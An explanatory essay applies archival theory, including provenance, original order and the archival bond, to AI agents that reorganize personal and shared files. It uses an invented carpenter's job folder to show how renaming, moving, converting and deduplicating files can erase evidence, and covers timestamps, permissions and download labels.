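# Preserving provenance and record integrity when AI agents reorganize people's documents

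## What is a record, and what do AI agents do when they tidy files?

People keep documents on computers and shared drives mostly for their own use, but some also serve as evidence, for example that a customer agreed to a price or that a load of timber cost what the buyer claims. Since late 2025, the large AI companies have released agents that sort, rename, convert and delete such files on request. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, in this case tools that read and change files. Part of a document's value as evidence lies in its name, its folder and the files stored with it, and tidying can change all of these even when the words inside the document stay the same. Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from archivists, who had to work out how documents serve as evidence long before there were computers.

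### Documents and records

A document is anything a person can read as a unit, such as a letter, a photograph or a spreadsheet. It becomes a record when someone makes or receives it in the course of an activity and keeps it as evidence of that activity. For example, a photograph of a timber receipt is a document. If the carpenter who bought the timber keeps the photograph to show what the job cost, the same unchanged file is also a record of the purchase.

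The international standard for records management, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), defines records along these lines and distinguishes them from other information by their role as evidence and their reliance on metadata, the data about a document that preserves its context. "Evidence" has a broader meaning here than in court, covering any complete and inviolate documentation of a transaction, provided someone can show that the documentation was created in the normal course of business.

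Archivists don't agree on what separates a record from a document. InterPARES Trust's *record*, an entry in a research project's glossary, notes that some archivists distinguish the two sharply and others don't, and that the legal definition varies by statute. The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists collects decades of attempts at a definition. In one from 2014, Gilliland finds a consensus that a record always goes with some action, transaction or event, and includes at least enough metadata to give evidence about it. But Lemieux wrote in 2001 that one person's "management information" is another person's "record". This is a problem for software, because reading a whole file won't settle whether somebody relies on it as evidence. That depends on what the person was doing and why the file is still there.

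The owner doesn't always know which files are records either. The International Council on Archives' *Records in Business Systems* (2019) warns that ordinary business software increasingly holds the only evidence of a process, though it wasn't designed to. The Council had more elaborate systems in mind, but the warning also applies to a folder on a sole trader's laptop.

### Provenance, authenticity, integrity, metadata, hash

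Daniels (1984) observed in *Archives and Records Management Resources* that archival terms are common words that have acquired specialized meanings, which makes them easy to misread.

Provenance is the account of who or what created, received and held a record, and as part of what activity. The timber receipt's provenance might be that a timber yard issued it, the carpenter photographed it the same afternoon, and the photograph has been in the folder for that job ever since.

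The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* says a record is authentic if it is what it purports to be, and was made or sent by the person who purports to have done so, at the time it purports. It says a record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. A record can easily have one quality without the other. A forged receipt that nobody has changed since the forger saved it has a kind of integrity but isn't authentic, while a genuine contract with its last page missing is authentic but incomplete. The Coalition lists reliability separately, meaning that the contents fully and accurately represent the facts, so a mileage log can be authentic and intact but still wrong.

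The second half of the Coalition's definition of integrity allows authorized additions and annotations, provided that they are explicit and traceable. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder has presumably authorized the tidying, at least in outline, but that doesn't ensure that anyone can later trace what the agent did.

Metadata is data about a file, such as its name, folder, dates, author and source. The Coalition counts a record's filename, format, size, title, creator, permissions and any audit log among its metadata. A filename helps people find a file, but a name like "final, signed 3 March" also contains a claim about the document that may not appear in the document itself.

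A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character value for a file of any size, and in practice changing any byte changes that value. A file's name and folder are not part of its contents, so renaming or moving the file doesn't change its hash. Converting it to another format does, so an email and a PDF of that email have different hashes even if they look the same on screen.

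Hashes also give "duplicate" a strict meaning. Two files with the same hash hold the same bytes, so deleting one loses no content. Discarding exact duplicates is accepted practice, and the US federal definition of records quoted by the Society of American Archivists excludes extra copies kept only for convenience of reference. Comparing hashes distinguishes exact duplicates from files that merely have similar names and text. To show later that a file has not changed, someone must have computed its hash earlier and stored it somewhere safe, which few people do for a folder of receipts.

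### How a file agent works

*Agents on the desktop*, a letter to readers from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the usual way to build an agent. A developer writes functions, called tools, for jobs such as file access and web search, and gives them to a large language model.

The user then picks a folder and types a goal. The model can't access the disk directly, so it produces a structured request, such as one to list the folder's contents. The surrounding program carries out the request and returns the listing, which the model uses to form its next request, perhaps to open a file, create a folder or move an item to a new path. The loop continues until the model makes no more tool requests and writes a closing summary. Agents can often run code as well, so one short script may rename several hundred files in a second or two.

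Records managers use the word "agent" for a person, group or organization that takes part in creating or managing records. A note in the ISO standard extends the term to software that routinely performs these processes, so an AI assistant that clears out a downloads folder every Friday seems to qualify.

Cowork, a product from the AI company Anthropic, is an example of this pattern. A user gives the model, Claude, access to one folder, where it can read, edit and create files. The first example in the January 2026 launch post, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), is a downloads folder in which Claude sorts and renames every file. Anthropic added that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, and that there was always some chance it would misinterpret an instruction.

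Cowork has changed a good deal since then. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Claude draws up a plan, splits complex work into subtasks and runs its code on Anthropic's servers, using the desktop app to access files on the user's machine. In Manual mode, Claude asks before it acts. In Auto mode, which is becoming the default on most paid plans, an automated check reviews actions instead, though Anthropic says it can miss risky ones. A third mode skips almost all approvals. Permanent deletion requires a separate prompt, in which the user must click "Allow". This protection doesn't cover renaming or moving files, because neither deletes anything.

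Anthropic has also published a worked example. In Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, the user asks Claude to evaluate the scattered files on a desktop and organize them by their contents. Claude starts with more than 180 items and ends with five folders:

| New folder | Items |
|---|---|
| Screenshots | 19 |
| Photos | 53 |
| Videos | 18 |
| Documents | 24 |
| Projects (folders of code) | 75 |

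It also removes three empty junk files and four empty folders, and consolidates the backup folders into Documents. The request was to sort by contents, but the files end up sorted almost entirely by type. A screenshot of a bank transfer is stored with a screenshot of a recipe, apart from any document about the payment. This is a good outcome for someone who wants a clear desktop. The closing summary gives totals for each folder, and users who can't find a file are advised to ask Claude where it went.

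Users ask for the same arrangement themselves. In *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files*, the newsletter writer wonderingaboutai told the agent to group a downloads folder by type and suggest how to subdivide and name the files. The writer also advised readers to back up first.

### Other products that do this

Cowork's competitors offer much the same service. Google brought its agent Gemini Spark to the Mac on 1 July 2026, and MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) gave the example of sorting PDFs from a Downloads folder into labelled subfolders. Users choose which folders Spark can see and can withdraw access at any time. Spark can also rename files, according to Google's *Gemini for macOS*. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July. According to its announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the agent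 clicks, types and moves files on the user's computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains that in the desktop app, a user can open a local folder and grant access to what the task needs.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced an experimental agent for volunteer testers that could organize a Downloads folder and convert files (*Copilot on Windows*, 2025). It told users to watch the agent's work closely because the agent might make mistakes. A year later, Microsoft demonstrated Copilot organizing, renaming and moving local files in Windows 11 once the user authorizes it (TecStudio, *Copilot do Windows 11 vai organizar arquivos locais após autorização do usuário*, 2026).

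Some of these agents work on shared storage, where the files may belong to a whole department. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork became generally available on 16 June 2026 and ran on Anthropic's models at that point, according to *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft says in its documentation that Cowork can reorganize files into new or existing folders, and that it works across OneDrive and SharePoint, its cloud drives for individuals and for teams. Google Drive has a more limited feature that suggests where loose files might go. Gemini won't move any of them without the user's permission, according to Google's *Let Gemini organize your files*.

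Most vendors rely on user approval as the safeguard. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) tells users that they approve each action before it happens, and Google's *Download Gemini for desktop*, which advertises a way to "clean up your folders", says they approve every action with one tap. Approval helps prevent outright accidents, which do happen with these agents, but it probably does less to protect evidence. A request to move a photograph into a folder called Images looks harmless, and to see the problem the user would have to remember why the photograph was stored somewhere else.

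Microsoft's *Cowork responsible AI FAQ* says that the product isn't intended for work that requires guaranteed accuracy without human review, and gives legal filings as an example. But when people ask an agent to tidy a messy folder, they don't have a legal filing in mind, and the dispute that makes the folder evidence may be two years away.

### The Ortega kitchen folder

In an invented example, a self-employed carpenter fits a kitchen in 2025 for a client named Ortega and keeps everything about the job in a folder called "Ortega kitchen". It holds seven files, one of them in a subfolder called "paid". In 2026 the carpenter gives an agent access to the folder and types "tidy this up".

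The agent reads the files, sorts them by type and gives them clearer names. It replaces the exported email with a PDF because a PDF opens anywhere. It treats the two quotes as versions of the same document and proposes to delete one as a duplicate. The carpenter sees a prompt about a single duplicate file and clicks "Allow". The agent also removes the "paid" subfolder, which is empty now that its only file has been moved.

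| Before | What it is | After |
|---|---|---|
| quote.pdf | The quote, with signature | PDFs/Kitchen Quote.pdf |
| quote REVISED do not use.pdf | A second version of the quote | Deleted as a duplicate |
| IMG_2043.jpg | Photograph of a timber receipt, $1,860 | Images/Timber Receipt.jpg |
| paid/IMG_2051.jpg | Photograph of a hardware receipt, $640 | Images/Hardware Receipt.jpg |
| An exported email | Agreement to change the worktop | PDFs/Worktop Email.pdf |
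| invoice 0114.xlsx | The invoice | Spreadsheets/Kitchen Invoice.xlsx |
| miles.txt | A note of 1,000 business miles | Text/Mileage Log.txt |

The result is easier to read than what the carpenter started with. It still has both receipts, with the same $2,500 on them, along with the signed quote, the invoice and the mileage. Anyone looking for the hardware receipt will find it faster.

Suppose Ortega disputes the bill, or a tax examiner asks about the carpenter's 2025 deductions. What did that folder prove before the agent tidied it, and what does it prove now?

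## Why do archivists keep records in the order their creator left them?

Nearly all the words in the Ortega folder survived the tidying, but an archivist would still say that the folder proves less than it did, because archivists treat the arrangement of records as evidence too. They follow two rules about it. The first, respect des fonds, is to keep the records of different creators separate. (A fonds is all the records that one person or organization made or received in the course of its activities.) The second, original order, is to keep each creator's records in the arrangement that the creator gave them.

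An agent can break either rule. If two sole traders share a drive and the agent pools their invoices in one folder, it mixes two fonds. The agent that sorted the Ortega folder by file type kept the carpenter's records separate from everyone else's but destroyed their original order.

### From subject sorting to the fonds

Until the early nineteenth century, archivists sorted papers by subject, place or date, and freely mixed papers from different sources. The French Revolution brought the records of abbeys, royal ministries, émigré princes and the Paris courts into one depository, the Archives nationales. Its first two directors, Armand Camus and Pierre Daunou, treated these records as one collection and divided them into five sections, including a "historical" one for documents that seemed especially interesting. According to Duchein (1983), in *Theoretical Principles and Practical Problems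 of Respect des fonds in Archival Science*, the mixing made it impossible in many cases to establish where a document had come from.

The remedy came from the Ministry of the Interior, which oversaw the archives of the French departments. On 24 April 1841 the minister signed a circular by Natalis de Wailly, a historian who worked there. It required archivists to gather all the documents that came from one body, establishment, family or individual, and not to confuse them with documents that only referred to it. A tax inspector's notes about an abbey, for example, belong with the inspector's papers, not the abbey's. De Wailly defended the rule by arguing that under any other system, archivists ran a great risk of not knowing where to find a document.

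The circular was more modest than its later reputation suggests. It applied only to records from before 1789, and it appealed partly because inexperienced archivists could follow it without supervision. But its influence lasted, and Archives de France, the national archives directorate, traces the classification scheme of the departmental archives to it. CLIR's *The Archival Paradigm* recounts that by 1909 the historian Waldo Gifford Leland was urging archivists in the United States to organize records by provenance and give up library methods.

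Duchein supports the rule but concedes that it is easier to state than to define. The creator of a ministry's records could be the ministry, one of its directorates, or a single office. At one extreme, the socialist countries of Eastern Europe treated all state documents as a single fonds. Duchein looks for a body with its own name and legal existence, defined powers, a known place in the hierarchy, and a head who can decide at least some matters alone. This works well enough for a government agency but is less help with a shared drive, where a project team with no legal existence may have made most of the files.

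De Wailly's rule settled which records belong together but not how to arrange them within the fonds. Prussian archivists kept official papers in the order the agency had used. The fullest statement of this approach was the 1898 Dutch *Manual for the arrangement and description of archives* by Muller, Feith and Fruin, which the Society of American Archivists reissued in English in 2003. They held that an archivist must base the arrangement on the collection's original organization, which would mostly match that of the office that produced it. They compared an archive to a living organism, which grows as the office does its work and changes when the office's functions change. An international congress in Brussels unanimously adopted a version of their rule in 1910.

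Archivists normally use "original order" to mean the last arrangement that the creator actively used, not the earliest. They have disagreed about where to look for it. MacNeil explains in *Archivalterity* (2008) that Muller looked to the structure of the office, his rival Theodoor van Riemsdijk to its working procedures, and the English archivist Sir Hilary Jenkinson mainly to its functions.

Jenkinson knew that without such a rule, records can be rearranged repeatedly. The English State Papers had one classification in 1545, and successive keepers reclassified them in about 1620, in about 1680, between 1764 and 1800, and between 1848 and 1862. The papers then went to the Public Record Office, which rearranged them again.

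### Arrangement as evidence

The original order of an office's files depends on how its staff work, because they file papers so that they can find what they need while doing a job. In 1996 the archival theorist David Bearman explained in *Item Level Control and Electronic Recordkeeping* that the order of paper records dictated how an office could use them, and so gave evidence of how it conducted its business.

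People also rarely file things to persuade anyone. MacNeil, in *Archival Theory and Practice* (1994), calls archives "impartial as to creation", meaning that people make them to carry out an activity and not as ends in themselves. The contents can still be false, but the arrangement is a kind of evidence that nobody set out to produce, and it can contradict what the documents assert.

Anyone who re-sorts papers by subject has to choose the subjects, and Duchein points out that almost any document would fit under two or three. An architect's plan could go under the name of the architect or the name of the building. If it stays in the city's file on the construction of that building, nobody has to choose. People who re-sort papers choose by what seems important to them, often long after the papers were created and for a different purpose.

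When someone rearranges records, the new order is evidence of that person's opinion. With paper records, it replaces the evidence that the original order gave about the creator, because a sheet can only be in one place and there's usually no way to recover the original order from the new one.

Two standard examples show what a reader can learn from a document's position. The American archivist Theodore Schellenberg described a map among the records of an exploring expedition. Finding it there tells a reader something about the expedition, and the map loses much of its interest if a curator moves it to a map collection. Jenkinson's example was a newspaper cutting in a foreign ministry file. Anyone can get another copy of the newspaper, but the cutting's place in the file shows which business the officials thought the article was relevant to.

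Even filing mistakes can be informative. Bearman warns that an archivist who moves a misfiled item to its correct place distorts the record. If a safety warning spent three years in the wrong drawer, the misfiling may explain why nobody acted on it.

In the Ortega folder, the hardware receipt was in a subfolder called "paid" and the timber receipt wasn't. Perhaps Ortega had reimbursed the carpenter for the hardware but not for the timber, which would matter a good deal in a dispute over the bill. Perhaps "paid" meant something else, or the carpenter forgot to move the other receipt. Both receipts are now in a folder called Images, so nobody looking at it would know to ask why they had been filed separately. An arrangement can be evidence, but how much it is worth depends on the case, and here the evidence is weak because it fits several explanations.

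### The archival bond

Luciana Duranti, who worked on electronic records at the University of British Columbia, gave the idea its strictest form in the archival bond, the network of relationships between a record and the others in its group. The Italian archivist Giorgio Cencetti had defined the bond earlier. In passages from 1997 that InterPARES Trust reproduces, Duranti writes that the bond arises when the creator sets a document aside with others, and that it keeps growing until the activity that produces the records ends. Every record has an archival bond, and the bond's nature depends on the record's function within the group.

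This causes a problem for software that removes duplicates. Duranti and Guercio (1997), in *Research Issues in Archival Bond*, observe that several identical documents become distinct records once each has its own bond. Suppose the carpenter keeps one copy of the signed quote in the job folder and another in a folder for a loan application. The two files have the same hash, so deleting one loses no content, but it does lose the evidence that the carpenter used this quote to apply for the loan.

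Duranti also separates the bond from context. She places the legal system and the organization around a record outside the record, but considers the bond part of it, and holds that a document without a bond isn't a record. Other theorists reject this and argue that the bond that matters is between a record and the business process that produced it, and that documents are related to each other only through that process.

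The two sides might disagree about a photographed receipt left loose on a desktop. It has a clear link to a purchase, but nobody has filed it with anything. The difference probably matters little to someone reorganizing files, since the folder is often the only visible sign of either kind of bond.

### Do digital files have an original order?

On paper, a record's location expresses the bond without anyone having to write it down. Duranti argued in 2010, in another passage on the InterPARES Trust site, that in digital systems somebody has to state the bond in the metadata. By then archivists had been arguing about electronic records for well over a decade. Henry, in *Schellenberg in Cyberspace* (1998), contrasts the first writers on the subject, who thought traditional theory would still apply, with followers of Bearman, who wanted a new paradigm.

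Bearman reasoned that a paper record is a physical thing, while an electronic record is a logical one. Software can show the same electronic records in many arrangements, and what each person can do with them depends on the program and that person's permissions. So the way a storage device organizes records is not evidence of how anyone used them. That evidence has to come from metadata created at the same time as the record. Bearman concluded that archivists had mistaken a practical method for a principle. They needed documentation of how the records related to each other and to the work, which the physical order of paper records had happened to supply.

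MacNeil wrote in 1994 that preserving original order had always meant preserving the relations between documents, and that for electronic records this would increasingly mean preserving the "data directories" that describe those relations. In *Original order in the digital world* (2015), Niu contrasts Bearman, who denies that storage reflects the original order, with MacNeil, who finds that order in the directories.

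MacNeil and Bearman seem less opposed in MacNeil's own article. Just before the sentence about directories, MacNeil accepts that computers store electronic records at random, mostly under obscure titles, and that metadata captures their context. A "data directory" in that passage sounds more like a description of the data than a folder on a disk. If so, MacNeil and Bearman largely agreed, and neither said much about folders that people create and name themselves, such as "Ortega kitchen".

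Niu deals with such folders by separating the layers of storage. The computer writes the bits, at the lowest layer, wherever there is room. The user can see and change the folder structure, which is a higher layer. The folders reflect real relations between records only if someone had those relations in mind when making them. On this account, Bearman is right about bits and about systems that file records automatically, but a person's own folders may well express an order.

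Some people find evidence even in the order of bits on a disk. A Library of Congress (2013) blog post compares this order to the layers of earth at an archaeological site, and researchers have found the remains of earlier software on an old floppy disk. Niu thinks the order of bits doesn't help people understand a collection, which seems right for most readers, though perhaps not for a forensic examiner.

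The 2002 version of the OAIS reference model, a framework for digital archives from an international committee on space data systems, also addresses original order. Niu quotes a statement from one of its appendices, in which a division of the US National Archives places original order in the logical structure of files and databases and in the producer's indexing. That could cover both a folder tree and a database, but the appendix doesn't elaborate, and Niu finds it unclear which side it supports.

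In *Original Order in Digital Archives*, Zhang (2012) examined what archivists receive by studying three projects and interviewing their staff in late 2009. At the Wellcome Library in London, which collects the papers of individuals and small organizations, most files arrived in a single folder structure that worked much like a filing cabinet. Canadian government files each came with a single classification code. In a project led by Arizona's state archives, records came with enough metadata to sort them in several ways, so they had no single fixed order.

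These are only three cases, and old ones, but the first is the closest to what desktop agents work on. A carpenter's laptop has no classification scheme and little descriptive metadata, so its folders are probably the only record, if there is one, of which files belong together.

More radical critics regard respect des fonds as a product of paper recordkeeping. In a database, they point out, the order depends on the query, and the creator's arrangement is only one of many that a reader might want. They would keep that arrangement but stop giving it priority over other connections between records. This is reasonable where a system has stored those other connections. But it assumes that the creator's arrangement is still available, which it isn't after an agent has moved the files without recording where they were.

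### Records with several arrangers

In a later article, MacNeil criticizes the principle on other grounds. Records that last for a long time usually pass through many hands, and archivists partly construct the "original" order they restore. One of MacNeil's examples is the Bakunin family archive in Russia. By the late nineteenth century, its papers were sorted by year and sewn into notebooks, and the women of the family had done much to shape the collection. A historian then took it apart and wrote notes on the letters, a Soviet scholar reorganized it again, and the institution that now holds it divided it into 661 units by author. It is unclear which of these orders an archivist should restore.

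MacNeil argues that every rearrangement is part of the records' history and that archivists should document it. Alongside the archival bond, MacNeil proposes a "custodial bond", the relation between records and the people who have looked after them. By this reasoning, the agent's tidying is also part of the Ortega folder's history, and no less legitimate than the earlier rearrangements.

That is a fair point against treating the creator's order as sacred, but it makes documentation more important. Historians can reconstruct some of what happened to the Bakunin papers because the pages still have old numbering and thousands of needle holes along the folds. An agent that moves a file to another folder leaves no such physical marks.

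MacNeil's second case shows how an arranger can mislead even with good intentions. In the 1850s Francesco Bonaini, the first director of the State Archive of Florence, wanted the records arranged to follow the city's political history. Under his direction, archivists split the records of a tribunal for orphans into two fonds, one for the Republic and one for the Principate. The split wrongly suggests that the tribunal had broken down between the two regimes.

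### Messy folders, search and archivists who rearrange

Many people's folders have no meaningful order to preserve. Archivists have received files from donors who saved them on whatever floppy disk was at hand. Schellenberg thought that archivists needn't respect a chaotic order, and the American archivist Frank Boles wrote in 1982 that they should respect an order when it is usable. A downloads folder with 900 files probably shows little about its owner beyond what arrived and when.

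Zhang replies that archivists should at least preserve the context of an order, or of the lack of one, so that later readers can understand the records within it. People can still tidy the mess if they record it first. This argument is persuasive mainly because listing files on a computer takes so little effort, and it would be much weaker for a warehouse of paper. An agent would also struggle to judge which messes are meaningless, since a name like "quote REVISED do not use" looks like clutter to anyone who doesn't know the job.

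Search may make the original order seem unnecessary, because a computer can find any document by its words, wherever it is filed. Some of the archivists in Zhang's study said that plenty of readers just want a picture of an old car and don't care whose files it was in. For those readers, search is better than a folder tree.

Search works less well for evidence, because the connection between two documents often isn't in the text of either. The timber receipt names a yard and a price but presumably not Ortega, so a search for "Ortega" would miss it if an agent had moved it to a general folder of receipts. A better search tool could match the dates and amounts, and a capable model might guess the job correctly. But the tool would still be inferring the connection, whereas the carpenter, who bought the timber, recorded it by filing the receipt with the job.

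The hardest objection to answer is that archivists rearrange records themselves, so an agent should be allowed to do the same. The Dutch manual allowed rearrangement, and required archivists to undo the superficial arrangements of their predecessors. When files arrive at the Wellcome Library in disorder, the archivist uses knowledge of the creator to give them a structure.

The usual answer is that archivists document what they do. Japanese archivists have a method for this, phased archival processing, whose first phase is to record the existing order or chaos of the materials. With digital files they can go further, and Niu describes archives that keep an untouched copy of a donor's disk while they reorganize a second copy. (The account of who processed the records, and with what tools, is now called paradata.)

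Archivists don't always follow this practice. According to *The clash between domestic and Western traditions*, Japan is the only place where archivists consider it indispensable to record the existing order first, and the historian John Randolph writes that the Bakunin papers were reorganized for decades, largely in secret, inside their archive. An agent that kept a full list of the original paths would do better than many archivists have done. The closing summary in Anthropic's example gave only totals for each folder, so it would not do better.

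### Changing the description instead of the files

Archivists can partly resolve the conflict between tidiness and evidence by leaving the records physically in place and listing them in a different order in a description.

Archivists have long used descriptions and indexes to present records in arrangements that differ from their physical order. They store large maps and photographs apart from the letters they came with, because the materials need different storage conditions, and reunite them in the finding aid, the written guide to the collection. Niu gives the example of a paper filing system with two card indexes, one ordered by date and the other by title. A clerk can sort either set of cards without moving the records. Followers of the Australian archivist Peter Scott apply the same idea to the fonds, the whole body of records from one creator. They keep the physical order of items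 within each series and reconstruct the fonds only in the description.

The same distinction applies on a computer, where sorting files and moving them can look alike on the screen. When a user clicks on the date column, the files appear in a new order but stay in their folders. If an agent instead moves them into folders called PDFs and Images, the old folder structure is lost unless someone saved it.

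The agent could have given the carpenter a list of the seven Ortega files grouped by type, with a clear title for each, or used links or tags in a similar way. All seven files would have stayed where they were, including the receipt in "paid". But the folder would have looked as untidy as before, and the carpenter had asked for it to be tidied.

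## What disappears when a file is renamed, moved, converted or merged?

The carpenter's agent renamed files, moved them, converted one and deleted one. People call all of this tidying, but each operation damages something different.

Whether an operation loses a fact about a file depends mainly on where the computer stores that fact. A document's words are inside the file, and so are the time and camera model that a phone writes into a photograph. The file's name, folder and dates are outside it, in an index that the disk's file system maintains. macOS and Linux can also attach small labels called extended attributes to a file, and Windows has a similar feature, alternate data streams. These labels aren't part of the file's contents, so they don't affect its hash, and an ordinary folder window doesn't show them.

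### Renaming

When an agent renames a file, the file system changes an entry in its index but leaves the contents, the hash and the dates people normally see unchanged. Forensics Wiki lists the modified, accessed and created dates as unchanged by a rename on Windows. *A systematic approach to understanding MACB timestamps on Unix-like systems* (Thierry and Müller, 2022) reports automated tests on Linux and macOS. A rename updated only the "status change" date on Linux, which few people look at, and no dates on macOS. A new status change date shows that something about the file changed, but changing the permissions also updates it, and it doesn't record the old name.

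A file's old name matters when it held information that the contents don't, as in "quote REVISED do not use". Names like "contract v1" and "contract v2 final" show the order in which somebody wrote the drafts and which one they chose.

Even automatically generated names can be useful. IMG_2043.jpg and IMG_2051.jpg come from a phone's running count, so the phone took the timber photograph first and probably seven others before the hardware one. If the carpenter later produced a third receipt, the name IMG_2047 would fit the sequence, but if it were IMG_3312, someone checking the records might ask why the receipt was photographed so much later.

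The agent renamed the files after their contents. It called a photograph of a timber receipt Timber Receipt.jpg, a name anyone who opened the photograph could have given it. The new names add no evidence, and nobody could work out the old ones by reading the files.

On Windows, a forensic examiner may still be able to recover an old name. The NTFS file system, which most Windows disks use, can keep a journal that logs both the old and the new name at every rename. But the journal has a limited size and discards its oldest entries, so on a busy computer it probably won't still contain renames from a tidying session a year earlier.

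Archivists sometimes deliberately remove meaning from filenames. The Rockefeller Archive Center used to give its scans names like RF_RG1_3_FA209_S110_B31_F182_001.tif, which abbreviated the original's place in the collection. It now uses plain identifiers and keeps the description in its catalogue, because software can match identifiers across systems. At first the identifier is a number from the system that handles researchers' requests. The Center periodically deletes that system's data, after which the number would no longer match any record, so it renames each file to its catalogue identifier once the request is complete. An agent can safely give a file almost any name if somebody keeps a table linking the new name to the old one for as long as the file exists.

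### Moving

On a single disk, moving a file is also just a change to the index. According to the GNU manual for *mv*, the standard Linux command for moving files, the command ordinarily renames the file and copies it only when the destination is on a different file system. So the contents, hash and dates stay the same, but the file has a new path and sits among different files, which breaks whatever archival bond the old folder expressed. Moving a file can also affect other software that relies on its location.

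Moving a file can change who has access to it. According to Microsoft's *Examine permissions when copying and moving files*, most files have no permissions of their own and inherit those of their folder. When someone moves such a file, it takes on the permissions of the new folder. If an agent moves a letter about a pay dispute from a manager's private folder to a shared one called Letters, everyone with access to Letters can read it. The letter also loses its old permissions, which were evidence of who could have read or altered it before the move.

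A file's retention rules can change in the same way. In Microsoft's cloud storage, an organization can label a folder to set how long to keep its files, and a file moved into the folder inherits that retention label. Some labels count from the date the file was created and others from the date it was last modified. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Be Careful with Retention Labels Configured with Created Date Expiration* (2025) warns administrators about this difference. An agent that moves a contract to another folder could therefore change when the system deletes it.

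Spreadsheets can lose their connections to each other. A cell in one Excel workbook can take its value from another workbook, and Microsoft's *Description of workbook link management and storage in Excel* explains that Excel stores the path differently depending on where the two files are:

- If the source workbook is in the same folder or a subfolder, Excel stores a relative path, such as Files/Source.xlsx. The link survives if someone moves both workbooks and keeps them in the same position relative to each other.
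- If the workbooks are in sibling folders on one drive, Excel stores the path from the top of that drive.
- If they are on different drives, it stores the full path. In this case and the previous one, the link can survive a move of the workbook that contains it, but not a move of the source.

Sorting files by type can break links between workbooks. Two linked workbooks from the same folder would both move to Spreadsheets and the link would still work, but it would break if the source had been in a subfolder. Microsoft's *Fix broken links to data* describes how to repair the link by entering the source's new path, but the user has to know where the source went. Until someone repairs the link, it still contains the old path, which is a small piece of evidence about how the files were arranged.

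### Copying, and moving to another disk

Dates are most at risk when an agent copies files. On Windows, a copy keeps the original's modified date but gets a new creation date, even on the same disk, according to Microsoft's 2007 support article *Description of NTFS date and time stamps for files and folders*. A move keeps both dates, even between disks. If the carpenter took a photograph in 2025 and an agent copied it in 2026, the copy's creation date would be a year later than its modified date. Someone who doesn't know this rule might mistake an ordinary copy for tampering.

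When Thierry and Müller moved files between disks on Linux, the files kept their modified date but got a new creation date. On macOS, files kept both dates, though Thierry and Müller tested only version 10.13, with a file system that Apple has since replaced. The ordinary Linux copy command gives the copy all new dates by default. Its manual page, Arch Linux's *CP(1)*, lists keeping timestamps and extended attributes as options.

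The disk's format also affects how a file's modified time is recorded. Many USB sticks use FAT, which records modified times only to the nearest two seconds and in local time. Microsoft (2004) notes that these times can therefore appear wrong after someone carries the disk to another time zone.

Agents often do this work by writing a short script, and the choice of command in that script can matter more than whether the agent copies or moves. Python, a common language for such scripts, has a standard module for file operations. Its manual, Python's *shutil*, warns at the top that even the module's better copying functions can't copy all of a file's metadata:

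| Command | What it does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| copy() | Copies contents and basic permissions | Creation and modified dates, among other metadata |
| copy2() | Also tries to keep the modified date | On Windows, the owner, access list and alternate data streams; on macOS, the resource fork and other metadata |
| move() | Renames the file on one disk; otherwise uses copy2() and deletes the original | Nothing on one disk except the old path; otherwise the same as copy2() |

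The copy2() command raises no error if it fails to preserve metadata. Similarly, on Linux, GNU documents an "archive" option for copying that tries to keep extended attributes but prints no message if it can't.

In the bug report *copy2 doesn't copy metadata on Windows and MacOS*, Tavares (2019) complained that Finder and Windows Explorer copy the labels attached to a file, while Python's copy2 command doesn't. So an agent's script can lose, without warning, information that a person would have kept by dragging the same file. A better command is the Windows tool robocopy, which, according to Microsoft, keeps time stamps by default and can copy the owner and access list on request.

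None of this affects an agent that only renames and moves files on one disk. But if the carpenter's agent had copied the files into new folders and then deleted the originals, the mileage note, miles.txt, would have been affected most. A photograph contains the time the phone took it, but a plain text file contains only the dates that somebody typed. The file system's dates are the only other sign of when the carpenter wrote the note, and if the script had used copy(), they would show the day the agent tidied up.

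### The label that shows where a download came from

Browsers on Windows add a label called Zone.Identifier to downloaded files so that other programs can treat them with caution. *Mark of the Web* (Stevens, 2025) explains that browsers also record the web address in this label, except in private browsing, and that Outlook labels attachments saved from emails. macOS uses extended attributes for the same purposes, and some of them hold details of the website a file came from (The Eclectic Light Company, 2020). If someone downloads a bill from a supplier's website, this label or attribute may be the only record on the disk of where they got it.

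macOS has elaborate rules about which attributes to keep. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which extended attributes does macOS Tahoe preserve?* (2025) describes five purposes for a file operation: copying, saving, sharing, syncing and backup. The group of attributes that includes the download address survives all of these except sharing, for instance by email. The quarantine mark, which triggers security checks on a downloaded file, also disappears when a program saves the file. Software that uses Apple's standard functions should follow these rules automatically, but software that works at a lower level may not.

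On Windows, the label survives copying to another NTFS disk but not to a FAT disk. It can also be lost, for example, when someone clicks "Unblock" in the file's properties or extracts the file from an archive with certain programs, according to text/plain (2016), a blog on browser security. Archive programs still differ in how much of the label they keep. Stevens (2025) reported in *WinRAR MoTW Propagation Privacy* that, since version 7.10, WinRAR has passed on only part of it to the files it extracts.

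Dalhousie Libraries acknowledges in its staff wiki that the label can show where a file came from, but says that it generally has no archival value and that archivists needn't preserve it. That is sensible for a library taking in thousands of files, but less obviously right for one disputed bill, where the address could support the holder's account of where it came from. Even then, the label is weak evidence, because text/plain also publishes a short script that writes one to any file.

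### Converting and re-saving

A conversion creates a new file with a new hash, so an old hash of the email can't show that the PDF is faithful to it. The new file also contains only what the converting program chose to carry over. (If a model rewrites or restructures the text along the way, it can introduce errors as well.)

In the Ortega folder, the agent turned an exported email into a PDF. A PDF of an email normally shows the sender, recipient, date, subject and message. The original also has headers that most people never see. These list the servers that handled the message, give it a unique identifier, and often identify the message it answered, which records the archival bond between the two. Many mail servers also add a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, which an expert can check against the original but not a PDF.

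Photographs can also lose their recorded time, camera model and location, because some programs drop this data when they convert or shrink an image. The carpenter's agent only renamed and moved the two receipts, so this data should still be there.

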